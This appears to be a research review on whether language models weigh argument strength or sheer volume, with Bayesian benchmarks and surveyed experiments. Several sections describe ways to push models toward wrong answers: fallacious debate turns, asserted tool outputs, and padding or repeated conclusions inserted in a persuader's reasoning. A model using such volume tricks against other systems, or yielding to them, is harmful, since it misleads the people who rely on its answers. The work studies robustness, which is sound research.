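# Do Language Models Update on Argument Strength or on Argument Volume?

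## What would it mean for a model to follow strength rather than volume?

Large language models often have to judge a question after reading text that argues for one answer. The text may come from a web search, a user who disagrees, other AI systems or the two sides of a debate. The judging model is the receiver, and the source of the arguments (a person, a document or another model) is the persuader. Both the strength and the volume of the arguments can move the receiver. Strength is how much an argument should change a rational reader's belief, given what the reader already knows. Volume is the amount of supporting text, meaning its length, the number of times it repeats a claim, or the number of passages that make the claim. If a receiver follows volume, anyone can steer it by writing more.

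Suppose a reader has to decide whether a wrong total in a firm's accounts came from a software fault or from a clerk's mistake in entering the figures. One passage argues for the software fault because the wrong total was already in the database an hour before the clerk logged in. Five other passages blame the clerk, but their only argument, reworded each time, is that the clerk was new to the job. A careful reader would still side with the software fault, and would be no less sure of it after the fifth passage about the clerk than after the first.

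### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule gives a precise meaning to "should" in the definition of argument strength. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the reader sees the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x). When several pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independent here means that, once we know whether the claim is true, seeing some of the pieces doesn't change the probability of the others.

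*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests models on dependent reports that are each right 65% of the time. One such report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so a reader who starts from even odds should end at a probability of 0.65. Three independent reports that agree have a combined ratio of about 6.4, which gives 0.865. Three copies of one report should still give 0.65, because once the reader has seen the first, the other two would look the same whether the claim was true or false, so their likelihood ratio is 1.

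The same arithmetic applies to arguments. From even odds, one argument with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a reader's probability for a claim to 0.91. Five independent arguments with a ratio of 1.3 each raise it to 0.79. Nine raise it slightly more than the single strong argument does, and twelve raise it to 0.96. So volume is sometimes good evidence, and a reader who changes their mind because of many weak but independent arguments may be right to do so. The mistake is to count extra words or repeated copies of an argument as further evidence.

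In the accounts example, if the database argument has a ratio of 10 and the point about the new clerk has a ratio of 1.3 in the other direction, the odds of a software fault are 10/1.3, a probability of 0.88. A receiver that mistook the five restatements of the clerk point for independent arguments would arrive at 0.73, which is a serious error, but it would still name the right cause. Twelve independent arguments against the software fault, each with a ratio of 1.3, would lower the probability to 0.30, and a rational reader would then change their conclusion.

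Likelihood ratios fit arguments less well than they fit reports. An argument may contain only what the reader could have worked out alone, and a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from a proof. Real readers, including models, have not worked out everything that follows from the information they have, so an argument can rightly change their beliefs. Its likelihood ratio then depends on how much easier it would be to produce an argument that good if the claim were true than if it were false. A reader that has already taken an argument into account, perhaps because the argument was in its training data, may therefore be right not to update on reading it again. The persuader's choice of points also matters, because a skilled persuader can find five plausible points in favour of almost any claim, so the mere existence of five is very weak evidence.

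### When sources share some of their errors

Real reports usually fall somewhere between independence and copying. Two newspapers may each interview the same witness, or two models may have learned from the same web pages. Statisticians call this source dependence: the reports share an origin and therefore share some of its errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For k sources with the same correlation ρ between the errors of every pair, that number is:

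k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with a common variance. If each estimate has error variance σ², the average of k correlated estimates has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, and the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. With a correlation of 0.5, five reports are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and twelve are equivalent to 1.85. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. Clemen and Winkler called such upper bounds "remarkably low". At a correlation of 1, any number of reports is equivalent to one.

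Clemen and Winkler's formula applies to numerical estimates, and the figures differ somewhat for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues worked out the exact values for three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the three are worth 1.70 independent reports, where the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, where the formula gives 1.36. A reader who started from even odds should therefore end at about 0.74 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, between the 0.65 for pure copies and the 0.865 for full independence. The popular instruction to count each source once is therefore exactly right for verbatim copies, but it discards evidence whenever the reports are less than perfectly correlated.

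### Three forms of volume and the test that separates them from strength

A rational reader responds differently to length, repetition and number of passages. A longer message deserves more belief to the extent that it adds premises or checkable figures. Padding has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a receiver that rewards it shows length bias, also known as verbosity bias. Repeating a claim without new evidence should not increase belief in it, and a receiver that becomes more confident anyway has repetition bias. Additional passages count as further evidence only to the extent that their sources are independent, so ten passages based on separate observations are strong evidence, while ten that trace back to one press release should count as one.

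In ordinary text, the three forms of volume tend to occur together. The passages about the clerk outnumber the one about the database, are longer in total, and repeat themselves. If a model's answer agreed with them, nobody could tell whether length, repetition, or number was responsible. Experimenters can separate these properties by varying one and holding the others constant. They can pad a single argument with neutral sentences, repeat one sentence within a single passage, or divide a fixed number of words among several passages.

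Strength and volume are also correlated, since people with a good case often have more to say. A receiver that prefers the longer of two messages might therefore be responding to its better content. A clean test varies the two factors independently, giving some receivers few strong arguments, some many strong ones, some few weak ones and some many weak ones. A rational reader who starts from even odds and uses the ratios above would end at the following probabilities.

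| | One argument | The same argument five times | Five independent arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (ratio 1.3 each) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Strong (ratio 10 each) | 0.91 | 0.91 | above 0.999 |

A receiver that follows volume alone would show large differences between the first column and the other two, and none between the rows. Most real receivers will show both kinds of difference, and the useful measure is how far each one departs from the corresponding difference in the table. The middle column matters most. A shift towards the side with more arguments isn't necessarily an error, because a rational reader would also shift if the additional arguments were independent. If they are restatements, any shift is bias.

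The weak point of every such test is how it decides which arguments are strong. An experimenter can know the exact likelihood ratio for coin tosses or reports of known reliability, but nobody knows it for arguments in ordinary prose. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as human ratings, whether the argument supports the true answer, or whether a sound argument has been deliberately damaged, for example by deleting a premise. An argument can score well on one of these and badly on another.

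### Reading a judgment from a model, and scoring the change

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. In an example from *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned 31% to "left" and 19% to "went" after the words "John took his hat and". An experimenter can measure a receiver's position in three ways. The simplest is to record the answer it writes. A finer measure is the probability it assigns to the token for each answer, such as A or B, at the point where the answer should appear. The experimenter can also ask the model to state a probability in words or figures and accept the reply as given. This last method doesn't require access to the model's token probabilities, which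 companies do not always provide.

Different ways of measuring a model's belief can disagree. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models evidence about a biased coin. They measured each model's belief by the token probability of heads on the next toss and by the model's stated estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses. An ideal observer would give the same probability of heads by both measures. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the token probability followed a written record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means that it tracked the record exactly. When a source in the prompt stated the chance of heads, the slope was 0.01. The stated estimates of the three smallest models showed the opposite pattern, with slopes of 0.32 or less for the record and mostly between 0.5 and 1 for statements about the coin. The gap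 was smaller in larger models, and the estimate of Qwen3.8-27B followed the record with a slope of 0.97. A study that uses only one measure may therefore report that a model ignored some evidence when the other measure would show that the evidence had an effect.

An experimenter can score the change between a receiver's judgments before and after the arguments with a persuasion rate or a flip rate. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which the receiver adopts the answer that the persuader argues for. It needs a baseline because some receivers already held that answer. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the receiver reverses its earlier answer. It also needs a baseline, because models sometimes change an answer when merely asked again. The experimenter can't use either rate to distinguish good updating from bad without comparing sound arguments with unsound ones.

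Both rates also depend heavily on how sure the receiver was at the start. A receiver that puts 0.6 on its answer will flip after reading an opposing argument with a likelihood ratio of 2, while one that puts 0.9 on its answer will rightly keep it after reading an opposing argument with a ratio of 5. Someone who looked only at flips would conclude that the weaker argument was more persuasive. Flip rates also can't distinguish the two receivers in the case of the accounts, because the one that ends at 0.88 and the one that wrongly counts restatements and ends at 0.73 both name the software fault.

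The shift in probability, posterior minus prior, does distinguish them and is the better score when the experimenter can measure it, but it has a milder version of the same defect. A report that is right 65% of the time moves a reader from 0.50 to 0.65, a gain of 15 points, but moves a reader who started at 0.90 by only about 4 points, even though the evidence is identical. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds removes this distortion. The result is the likelihood ratio that the reader implicitly assigned to the report, which the experimenter can compare with the correct one.

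### Three human experiments that model studies borrow

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published a study of argument quantity and quality in which people read messages containing three or nine arguments. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) reports that readers who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken) summarises Petty and Cacioppo's research as showing that good arguments persuade people who feel highly involved in the topic, but that quality makes no such difference to people who feel less involved.

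Wood and colleagues suggest that people may learn the rule of thumb that length implies strength if the strong messages they have encountered were usually longer and more detailed. Length is easier to judge than quality, which requires a careful look at the content. Computational research on persuasion has since adopted the rule as the "length-is-strength" heuristic. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes the density of premises in a text under this heuristic when the audience is not much involved.

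Petty and Cacioppo's idea of a strong argument differs from the Bayesian one. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) quotes their definition: a strong message is one that provokes mostly favourable thoughts in people told to think about it. By that standard, a fallacy that readers like is a strong argument. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that the definition also protects the theory from being disproved. If strong arguments failed to persuade attentive readers, researchers could decide that the arguments had not been strong rather than that the theory was wrong. Hustinx and colleagues add that "quality" mixes how desirable a policy's effects would be with how probable they are. Only the probability has a counterpart in a likelihood ratio. A study of language models that reuses the old materials will have the same ambiguities.

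The standard design for studying repetition comes from Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino's *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants read 60 plausible statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and rated how certain they were that each was true or false. Few students would have known the answers. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether these were true or false, and did not change for the rest. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect and usually explain it by ease of processing. A familiar sentence is easier to read, and readers take that ease as a sign of truth. Griffin and colleagues, who adapted the design for GPT-3, cite later work in which the effect disappeared when participants rated the statements' truth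 at first exposure, but Hasher and colleagues found the effect even though they used truth ratings in every session.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) found that people make the opposite error and give quantity too little weight. A draft with the full figures appears in Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They then saw twelve samples of results and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. Under Bayes' rule, only the surplus of heads over tails matters here, because each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by the same amount. Five heads and no tails, seven heads and two tails, and eleven heads and six tails all leave a surplus of five and a posterior probability of 88%. The students' median answers for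 the three samples were 92.5%, 77% and 64.5%.

Griffin and Tversky called the proportion of heads the strength of the evidence and the sample size its weight. Their "strength" is narrower than argument strength, which includes both. In the draft's analysis, the students gave the proportion nearly six times the influence of the sample size, although Bayes' rule gives the two equal influence. *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations* (Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) repeated the test on 111 people with real dice and real bets, corrected for attitudes to risk, and found a much smaller bias in the same direction. People's answers for samples with equal evidential value differed by about 6 points on average, compared with 20.6 points in the original. They still reacted least to the large samples.

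Experiments therefore have to test for two errors, because a model can be swayed by nine restatements of one argument and also give too little weight to a long record of independent observations. A single estimate can't reveal the second error, since one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin. Li and colleagues instead measure the weight of a model's belief by adding new tosses and checking how far its prediction moves.

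## Do better arguments move models more than worse ones?

A model may judge arguments well and still answer badly. In the case of the accounts, it could rate the database argument far above the point about the new clerk, and then blame the clerk when asked what caused the wrong total. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a model can tell a strong argument from a weak one (recognition), whether its answer changes more after a stronger argument (movement), and how much its own verdict on the arguments influences its answer (control). In most experiments so far, answers move in the right direction, but a model's verdict often has little influence on its answer.

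### Recognising a strong argument

The simplest way to test whether models recognize better arguments is to compare their ratings with people's. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had five professional annotators and four models rate the arguments in 51 debates. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE and DeepSeek R1. For each argument, the raters judged whether the debater gave reasons, whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, and whether they made the conclusion more likely. They also scored each argument's overall strength and picked a winner for each debate.

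The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. The annotators reached 0.86 among themselves on the questions about arguments. Agreement between models and annotators ranged from 0.0 to 0.6, and the best average for any model was 0.3. De Wynter and Yuan describe this as near-chance agreement. That fits Phi-3.5, which scored 0.0 on three questions, but GPT-4o reached 0.6 on consistency and relevance. GPT-4o also matched the annotators' labels 81% of the time on consistency, though this figure overstates its agreement because one label was much more common than the others.

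The models' scores often didn't match their own choice of winner either. On average, the debater with the higher total score was also the model's winner in 55% of debates, compared with 73% for the annotators. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was only 35%. The annotators are a weak standard for judging who won, since their agreement on the winner was only 0.41. Their agreement on the arguments was high, but this only means that they applied the same rules in the same way, not that they identified the strongest arguments.

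Ratings of persuasiveness have a similar problem. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) cites a finding by Durmus and colleagues (2024) that models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human judgments. The weak correlation could arise because models rate arguments badly, or because people are persuaded by things that have little to do with an argument's strength.

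Questions with a known answer avoid this difficulty. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave nine models arithmetic problems with a proposed answer and measured how well each model's quick verdict separated the true answer from seven wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Four of the models scored between 0.56 and 0.59. Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-31B, open-weight models from Alibaba and Google, scored 0.73 and 0.74. Qwen3-32B and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored between 0.88 and 0.93. Models therefore vary greatly in how well they recognize the right answer, even when it is beyond dispute.

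### Relevance and style on real web pages

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) is the best-known early study of movement. Its dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, with real paragraphs from web pages on each side. The receiver was given one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and was told to answer using only that text. Each paragraph was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs, in both orders, and its win rate is the share of these pairings in which the receiver's answer agreed with it. The receivers were GPT-4, Claude v1 Instant and three open-weight models, all long since superseded.

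A paragraph's win rate was unrelated to its readability or its number of different words. For every model except GPT-4, the best predictor was how closely the paragraph matched the question, as measured by a separate model that compares the meanings of texts. Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" paragraphs and compared the effects with that of adding a harmless "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

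A rational reader cares about relevance, because a page on another subject has a likelihood ratio of 1. But the added opening sentence contained no evidence, so any gain from it was a bias. The models' lack of response to references is harder to interpret, because a model wrote the edits, and a careful reader would give no weight to references simply attached to an existing text. ConflictingQA therefore shows that something other than strength moved these models, but it doesn't measure strength, so it can't show whether the better-supported paragraph tended to win.

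Wan and colleagues also had the models rate how convincing individual paragraphs were on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had almost no relation to the win rates, so using them to predict which text would change a model's answer would have worked little better than chance.

### Good and bad reasoning for the same conclusion

Keeping the conclusion fixed while damaging the reasoning gives a closer test of argument strength. Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues did this in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, using debates on 200 claims, such as that it should be illegal to declaw a cat. A GPT-3.5 persuader argued for each claim against either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for up to ten rounds. In one version, a helper model rewrote the persuader's replies to include fallacies, such as a personal attack or a false choice between two options. In another, the helper made the replies fair and logical,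 and in a third there was no helper.

In these tests, run in July and August 2023, fallacious arguments convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than logical ones and GPT-4 69% more often. Those are relative increases on a low base, since across all versions of the debate GPT-3.5 moved from disagreement to agreement in about 16% of cases and GPT-4 in about 20%. The helper's list of fallacies included "false information", and a receiver that can't check an invented statistic has some reason to believe it. The experiment therefore mixes errors of logic with false premises that would have been strong evidence if true, so the result doesn't clearly show a preference for bad arguments. The claims also have no agreed answers, so we can't tell whether a receiver that changed its mind moved towards the truth.

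Arithmetic allows a cleaner test. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave models school mathematics problems with no help, with a correct solution, or with a solution that had faulty steps but ended in the right number. Because both solutions ended in the right number, the model's accuracy roughly measures how often it adopted the solution's conclusion.

| | No solution | Correct solution | Faulty steps, right number |
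|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, correct answers | 8% | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5, stated confidence | 74% | 99.8% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, correct answers | 24% | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, stated confidence | 92% | 99% | 83% |

GPT-3.5 copied the number almost regardless of the steps that led to it. GPT-4o copied it much less often when the steps were faulty, and became less confident than it had been without any help. A number reached by faulty steps is still some evidence, since people who make mistakes often know the answer anyway, but it should count for less. GPT-4o therefore responded to the quality of the argument, while GPT-3.5 hardly did. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o on only 200 questions from each dataset, and neither model is recent.

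### Updates on graded evidence

For science questions, Kim and colleagues also wrote pairs of passages that both contained the right answer but differed in how strongly they supported it. The stronger passage might cite a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, or describe a controlled experiment instead of a witness's observation. Other pairs contrasted detailed passages with general ones, or recent findings with older ones. Both models stated higher confidence after the stronger passages, but their answers were not always more accurate.

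The pairs about sources and experiments come closest to varying strength alone. A detailed passage usually has more words as well as more content, and the date of a finding matters little when the science is long settled. Stated confidence is also hard to interpret, because it refers to whichever answer the model gives after reading, which may differ from the one it would have given before. When GPT-3.5 read deliberately false solutions to the mathematics problems, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The model may have kept its original answer despite the evidence against it, or the false solution may have led it to a new one.

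Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, measured how strongly models believed one fixed claim, that a defendant was guilty. The evidence came from the published trial records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, which cover 1674 to 1913. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded how strongly each piece of evidence supported or contradicted guilt, and crowdworkers largely agreed with the grades. Six models, in the role of the court, then read the evidence in three equal instalments without seeing the grades.

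Because the order of the evidence varied, the first instalment tests whether models respond to the strength of evidence. GPT-5, instructed to follow Bayes' rule, convicted in 87% of cases when the most incriminating evidence came first and in 22% when it came last. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model tested, convicted in 47% and 31%. For trials with roughly independent pieces of evidence, Cheng and colleagues multiplied the likelihood ratios implied by the grades and compared the result with the models' stated beliefs. The correlation with these Bayesian predictions was moderate for the large models and weaker for the small ones.

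All six models also convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards early evidence. Only the final round can establish such a bias, because until then the two groups of receivers have read different evidence and should disagree. A receiver could also match Gemini's grades without weighing evidence correctly, if it shares Gemini's mistakes about what counts as strong.

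Human approval is a looser test of whether a model responds to argument strength. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 exchanges in which DeepSeek-R1 argued for a claim and Llama-3.1-8B revised its opinion over three rounds. The reviewers judged the revisions reasonable in direction and size, yet Llama-3.1-8B was also the small model that responded little to the order of the trial evidence. People may accept an update as reasonable if it goes the right way by a plausible amount, and a model can do that without distinguishing much between strong and weak evidence.

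Model size matters in other tests too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports that Imran and colleagues (2025) compared the token probabilities of models from five families with Bayes' rule. They found a correlation of 0.91 between a model's coherence with the rule and the logarithm of its parameter count. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the finding may not carry over to the assistants that people use.

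### Fact and hearsay

The same sentence can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on where it came from. Suppose a fact has probability 0.8 if a claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A reader who starts from even odds and learns the fact should raise their probability for the claim to 0.80. Now suppose the reader only hears someone assert the fact, and that this person would assert it with probability 0.9 if the fact were true and 0.3 if it were false. The assertion then has probability 0.78 if the claim is true and 0.42 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so the reader should move only to 0.65. Hearsay from a speaker who is at all reliable should move belief in the same direction as the fact itself, but less far.

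Jhang tested whether models distinguish between learning something and hearing that someone said it. Each item had a short description of a scene, a statement about it, and a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. In one version, the new sentence followed "Here is something else you learned", and in the other it followed "Someone said that". The models gave a probability for the statement before and after reading the new sentence. Jhang tested 15 configurations (models with particular settings and methods of access), each on 120 or 240 pairs of scenes and statements.

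When the sentence was stated as a fact, every configuration moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. When it was presented as hearsay, 13 of the 15 configurations moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b moved only 0.9 points less, a difference too small to establish an effect, and the small Qwen3.5-4B moved 0.6 points more.

Most models therefore discount hearsay, but these results don't show whether they discount it enough, because the original annotators recorded only the direction in which each sentence should move belief, and "someone" has no stated reliability. Part of the discount also came from updates in the wrong direction, whereas a reader who merely trusted the speaker less would make smaller updates in the right direction. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the share of updates that went in the wrong direction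 rose from 16% for facts to 22% for hearsay. In OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, it rose from 9% to 12%.

The form of the question sometimes mattered more than the source of the evidence. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single probability, OLMo-2's average movement on stated facts fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, while hearsay reduced it by only 4.8 points. For gpt-6.1-sol, the new format reduced movement by 2.5 points and hearsay reduced it by 5.4. Jhang tried the longer format partly because models often answered near 0% or 100%, and a model that already reports 100% can't move up however strong the new evidence is.

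### How a proposed answer combines with the model's own

Kawada and Kellis offer a more exact account of movement. They gave a model a problem and a message proposing an answer, with no reasoning attached, and compared the model's probabilities with and without the message. One of their problems is 4 × 28 + 15. The right answer is 127, and the message might report that a calculator gave 137. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y before the message, and p(y) the probability afterwards. Their law is:

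p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) × boost(y)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To apply the law, raise each of the model's original probabilities to the power 1 + a. Then multiply the result for the proposed answer by a boost, whose size depends on the message and its source, and leave the other answers alone. Finally, divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. For any two answers, the total cancels out. The odds of the proposed answer against another one are therefore:

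posterior odds = (prior odds)^(1+a) × boost

When 1 + a equals 1, this is Bayes' rule and the boost is the likelihood ratio. When it is smaller, the model gives its own prior less weight than a rational reader would. For example, a model's odds might be 99 to 1 against the proposed answer when a message with a boost of 10 arrives.

| Weight on the prior (1 + a) | Odds against, after the prior shrinks | Probability of the proposed answer after a boost of 10 |
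|---|---|---|
| 1 (rational) | 99 to 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | 20 to 1 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 to 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.80 |

At a weight of 0.4, odds of 99 to 1 against the proposed answer shrink to about 6 to 1 before the model takes the message into account. A message that should leave the model 91% sure the answer is wrong therefore makes it favour that answer. A low weight moves the model's initial opinion towards even odds whether that opinion is right or wrong. If the odds had started at 99 to 1 in favour of the answer, the same message would bring the model to about 63 to 1, while a rational reader would reach 990 to 1.

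To measure the weight, Kawada and Kellis proposed several answers to the same problem, some of which the model already found more plausible than others. They compared the log odds of each answer with and without the message. The slope of that relation is 1 + a. It lay between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested on arithmetic, and between 0.13 and 0.69 in 51 combinations of models and tasks that included word problems, logic and physics. The fit is imperfect because some of the boost went to values near the proposed one.

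The weight depended on the apparent source of the answer. It was 0.30 to 0.85 when the answer came in a sentence from the user, and 0.00 to 0.44 when it came as the output of a tool. At 0.00, the value for the small Gemma-4-E4B, the model's own opinion about which answer was more plausible had no effect. All nine models also adopted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of about 18 percentage points. Some difference is rational, because a real calculator is better evidence than a belief, but the user's word is the model's only evidence that there was a calculator.

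The boosts were very large, though this is less clearly a fault. The smallest typical boost was 7 in natural-log units, a factor of about 1,100. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over 100 wrong answers. The probability that it reports a particular number is 0.9 if that number is right and 0.001 if some other number is right, which gives a likelihood ratio of 900. A boost of about this size would therefore be correct for a source this reliable, even if it gave only a bare number. The largest boost, 36 in the same units, is a factor of more than a thousand trillion and would require an almost infallible source.

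These results concern assertions, not arguments. They show how much weight models give their prior knowledge against an answer supplied from outside. If models gave that knowledge the same low weight against prose arguments, which Kawada and Kellis did not test, a model with good reasons to reject a claim would be too easy to persuade. Two different messages in succession reduced the influence of prior knowledge further, though models largely discounted an exact repeat.

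### Rejecting an answer and then adopting it

The mismatches in ConflictingQA and in the debate ratings suggest that a model's verdict has little effect on its answer. Kawada and Kellis tested this directly with logic problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Each problem is a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", and a solution sets every letter to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Checking a solution only requires going through the list. In one task, the model judged whether a proposed solution was valid. In another, it received the same proposal in a message and had to solve the problem itself.

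When checking solutions with room to work through the conditions, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the faulty ones, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When solving the problems, all twelve then adopted 93% to 100% of the faulty solutions they had rejected. Both rates were 100% for Qwen3-32B.

A model that called every solution invalid would look like an excellent checker on these figures, so Kawada and Kellis also asked the models about the separate conditions and averaged their accuracy on valid and invalid cases. By that measure, eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the models could therefore tell valid cases from invalid ones, though for some this ability was modest. Ten of the twelve did no better than guessing when they gave one-word verdicts on whole solutions.

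The gap also appeared in science problems. When a model had rejected a wrong answer as a checker, it still adopted that answer in 42% to 99% of trials, depending on the model and the task. The rate was above 80% in 13 of the 18 model-task combinations with enough data. Llama-3.1-70B reached 99.4% on finding open reading frames, the stretches of DNA that could code for a protein. The exception was a task that only required comparing two DNA strands position by position, where rejecting an answer measurably reduced the chance of adopting it.

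Part of the gap may reflect a difference in effort. On the science problems, models could use up to 4,096 tokens for working, but ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer, so they may have adopted bad answers because they didn't check them. Gemma-4-31B fits this explanation. It adopted 93% of the wrong answers when it had to reply at once, 45% in the third of trials where it worked for the shortest time, and 21% in the third where it worked longest. It was also the only model that replaced wrong answers with the correct one more often than it adopted them. On the logic problems, models may also have adopted bad answers because they couldn't find a solution of their own. Ministral-3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, solved only 2.6% of these problems unaided.

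Verdicts did have some influence in arithmetic. A rational reader with a well-calibrated and independent check would shift its log odds for an answer by one unit for each unit of log odds in the check's verdict. The nine models shifted by 0.23 to 0.57 units when a user proposed the answer. When a tool proposed it, they shifted by 0.08 to 0.50 units, except for Llama-3.1-70B, on which the verdict had no measurable effect.

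Kawada and Kellis also examined the internal activity of some of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a pattern that distinguished valid from invalid answers, but strengthening or weakening it barely changed the model's decision. The corresponding change in Gemma-4-E4B did alter the decision. When the researchers changed a model's answer by intervening on its internal activity, its stated verdict could change to match. A verdict that a model gives after answering may therefore result from the answer rather than be evidence of what produced it.

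## Does a longer message persuade more when it adds nothing?

Language models are often swayed by padding that a rational reader would ignore. In one experiment, researchers replaced a persuader's reasoning with meaningless text of the same length, and the receiver changed its answer almost as often. Models that grade answers have favoured longer ones since at least 2023, although several of the newest now mark padded answers down.

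### Replacing the reasoning with filler

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) investigates why reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, become more persuasive when the receiver can see that working. In the main test, Hunyuan-7B, a small reasoning model from Tencent, tried to persuade Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size that answers directly.

The questions came from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many academic subjects. Zhao and colleagues rearranged the options so that A was always right, and kept only the questions that the receiver had already answered correctly. They told the persuader to assume that option D was true and to explain why it made sense. The receiver then read the question and the persuader's message, and replied with a single letter. Only a switch to D, which was always wrong, counted as persuasion.

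The persuader's output had two parts, its working and a finished argument for D. The receiver saw the same finished argument in every version of the test, and only the text in place of the working changed.

| Text in place of the working | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own working | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
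| Another model's working on the same question | 32.4% |

The padding was a symbol that software adds to short texts so that they reach a standard length. The padding, the random tokens and the repeated conclusion each had exactly as many tokens as the working they replaced.

Real working raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points, and meaningless padding raised it by 16.0, about four-fifths as much. Repeating the conclusion raised it more than real working did. We can't infer that the content of the working added only the remaining 3.5 points, because the persuader was defending a wrong answer and may have written down doubts about it, which would have offset some of the effect of the working's length.

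The last row of the table shows that the receiver did respond to content. When Zhao and colleagues inserted working by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the persuasion rate fell 14 points below the rate with no working. They attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. But Gemini is a stronger model than Hunyuan-7B, and if its working revealed that D was wrong, the receiver should have been persuaded less often. Zhao and colleagues also didn't match the length of Gemini's working to the original, so this row differs from the others in length as well as content.

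### Separating length from repetition

Repeating a conclusion makes a message longer and more repetitive than showing no working. To separate length from repetition, Zhao and colleagues first gave each kind of filler a fixed number of tokens.

| Filler | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
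| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

Twenty padding symbols barely changed the persuasion rate, but a thousand raised it by more than 20 points. Only the amount of padding varied, so the added length, rather than better arguments, caused the increase. These two causes are usually hard to separate in longer messages. When Zhao and colleagues instead let persuaders write longer arguments, persuasion rates mostly rose too, but those arguments also contained more content.

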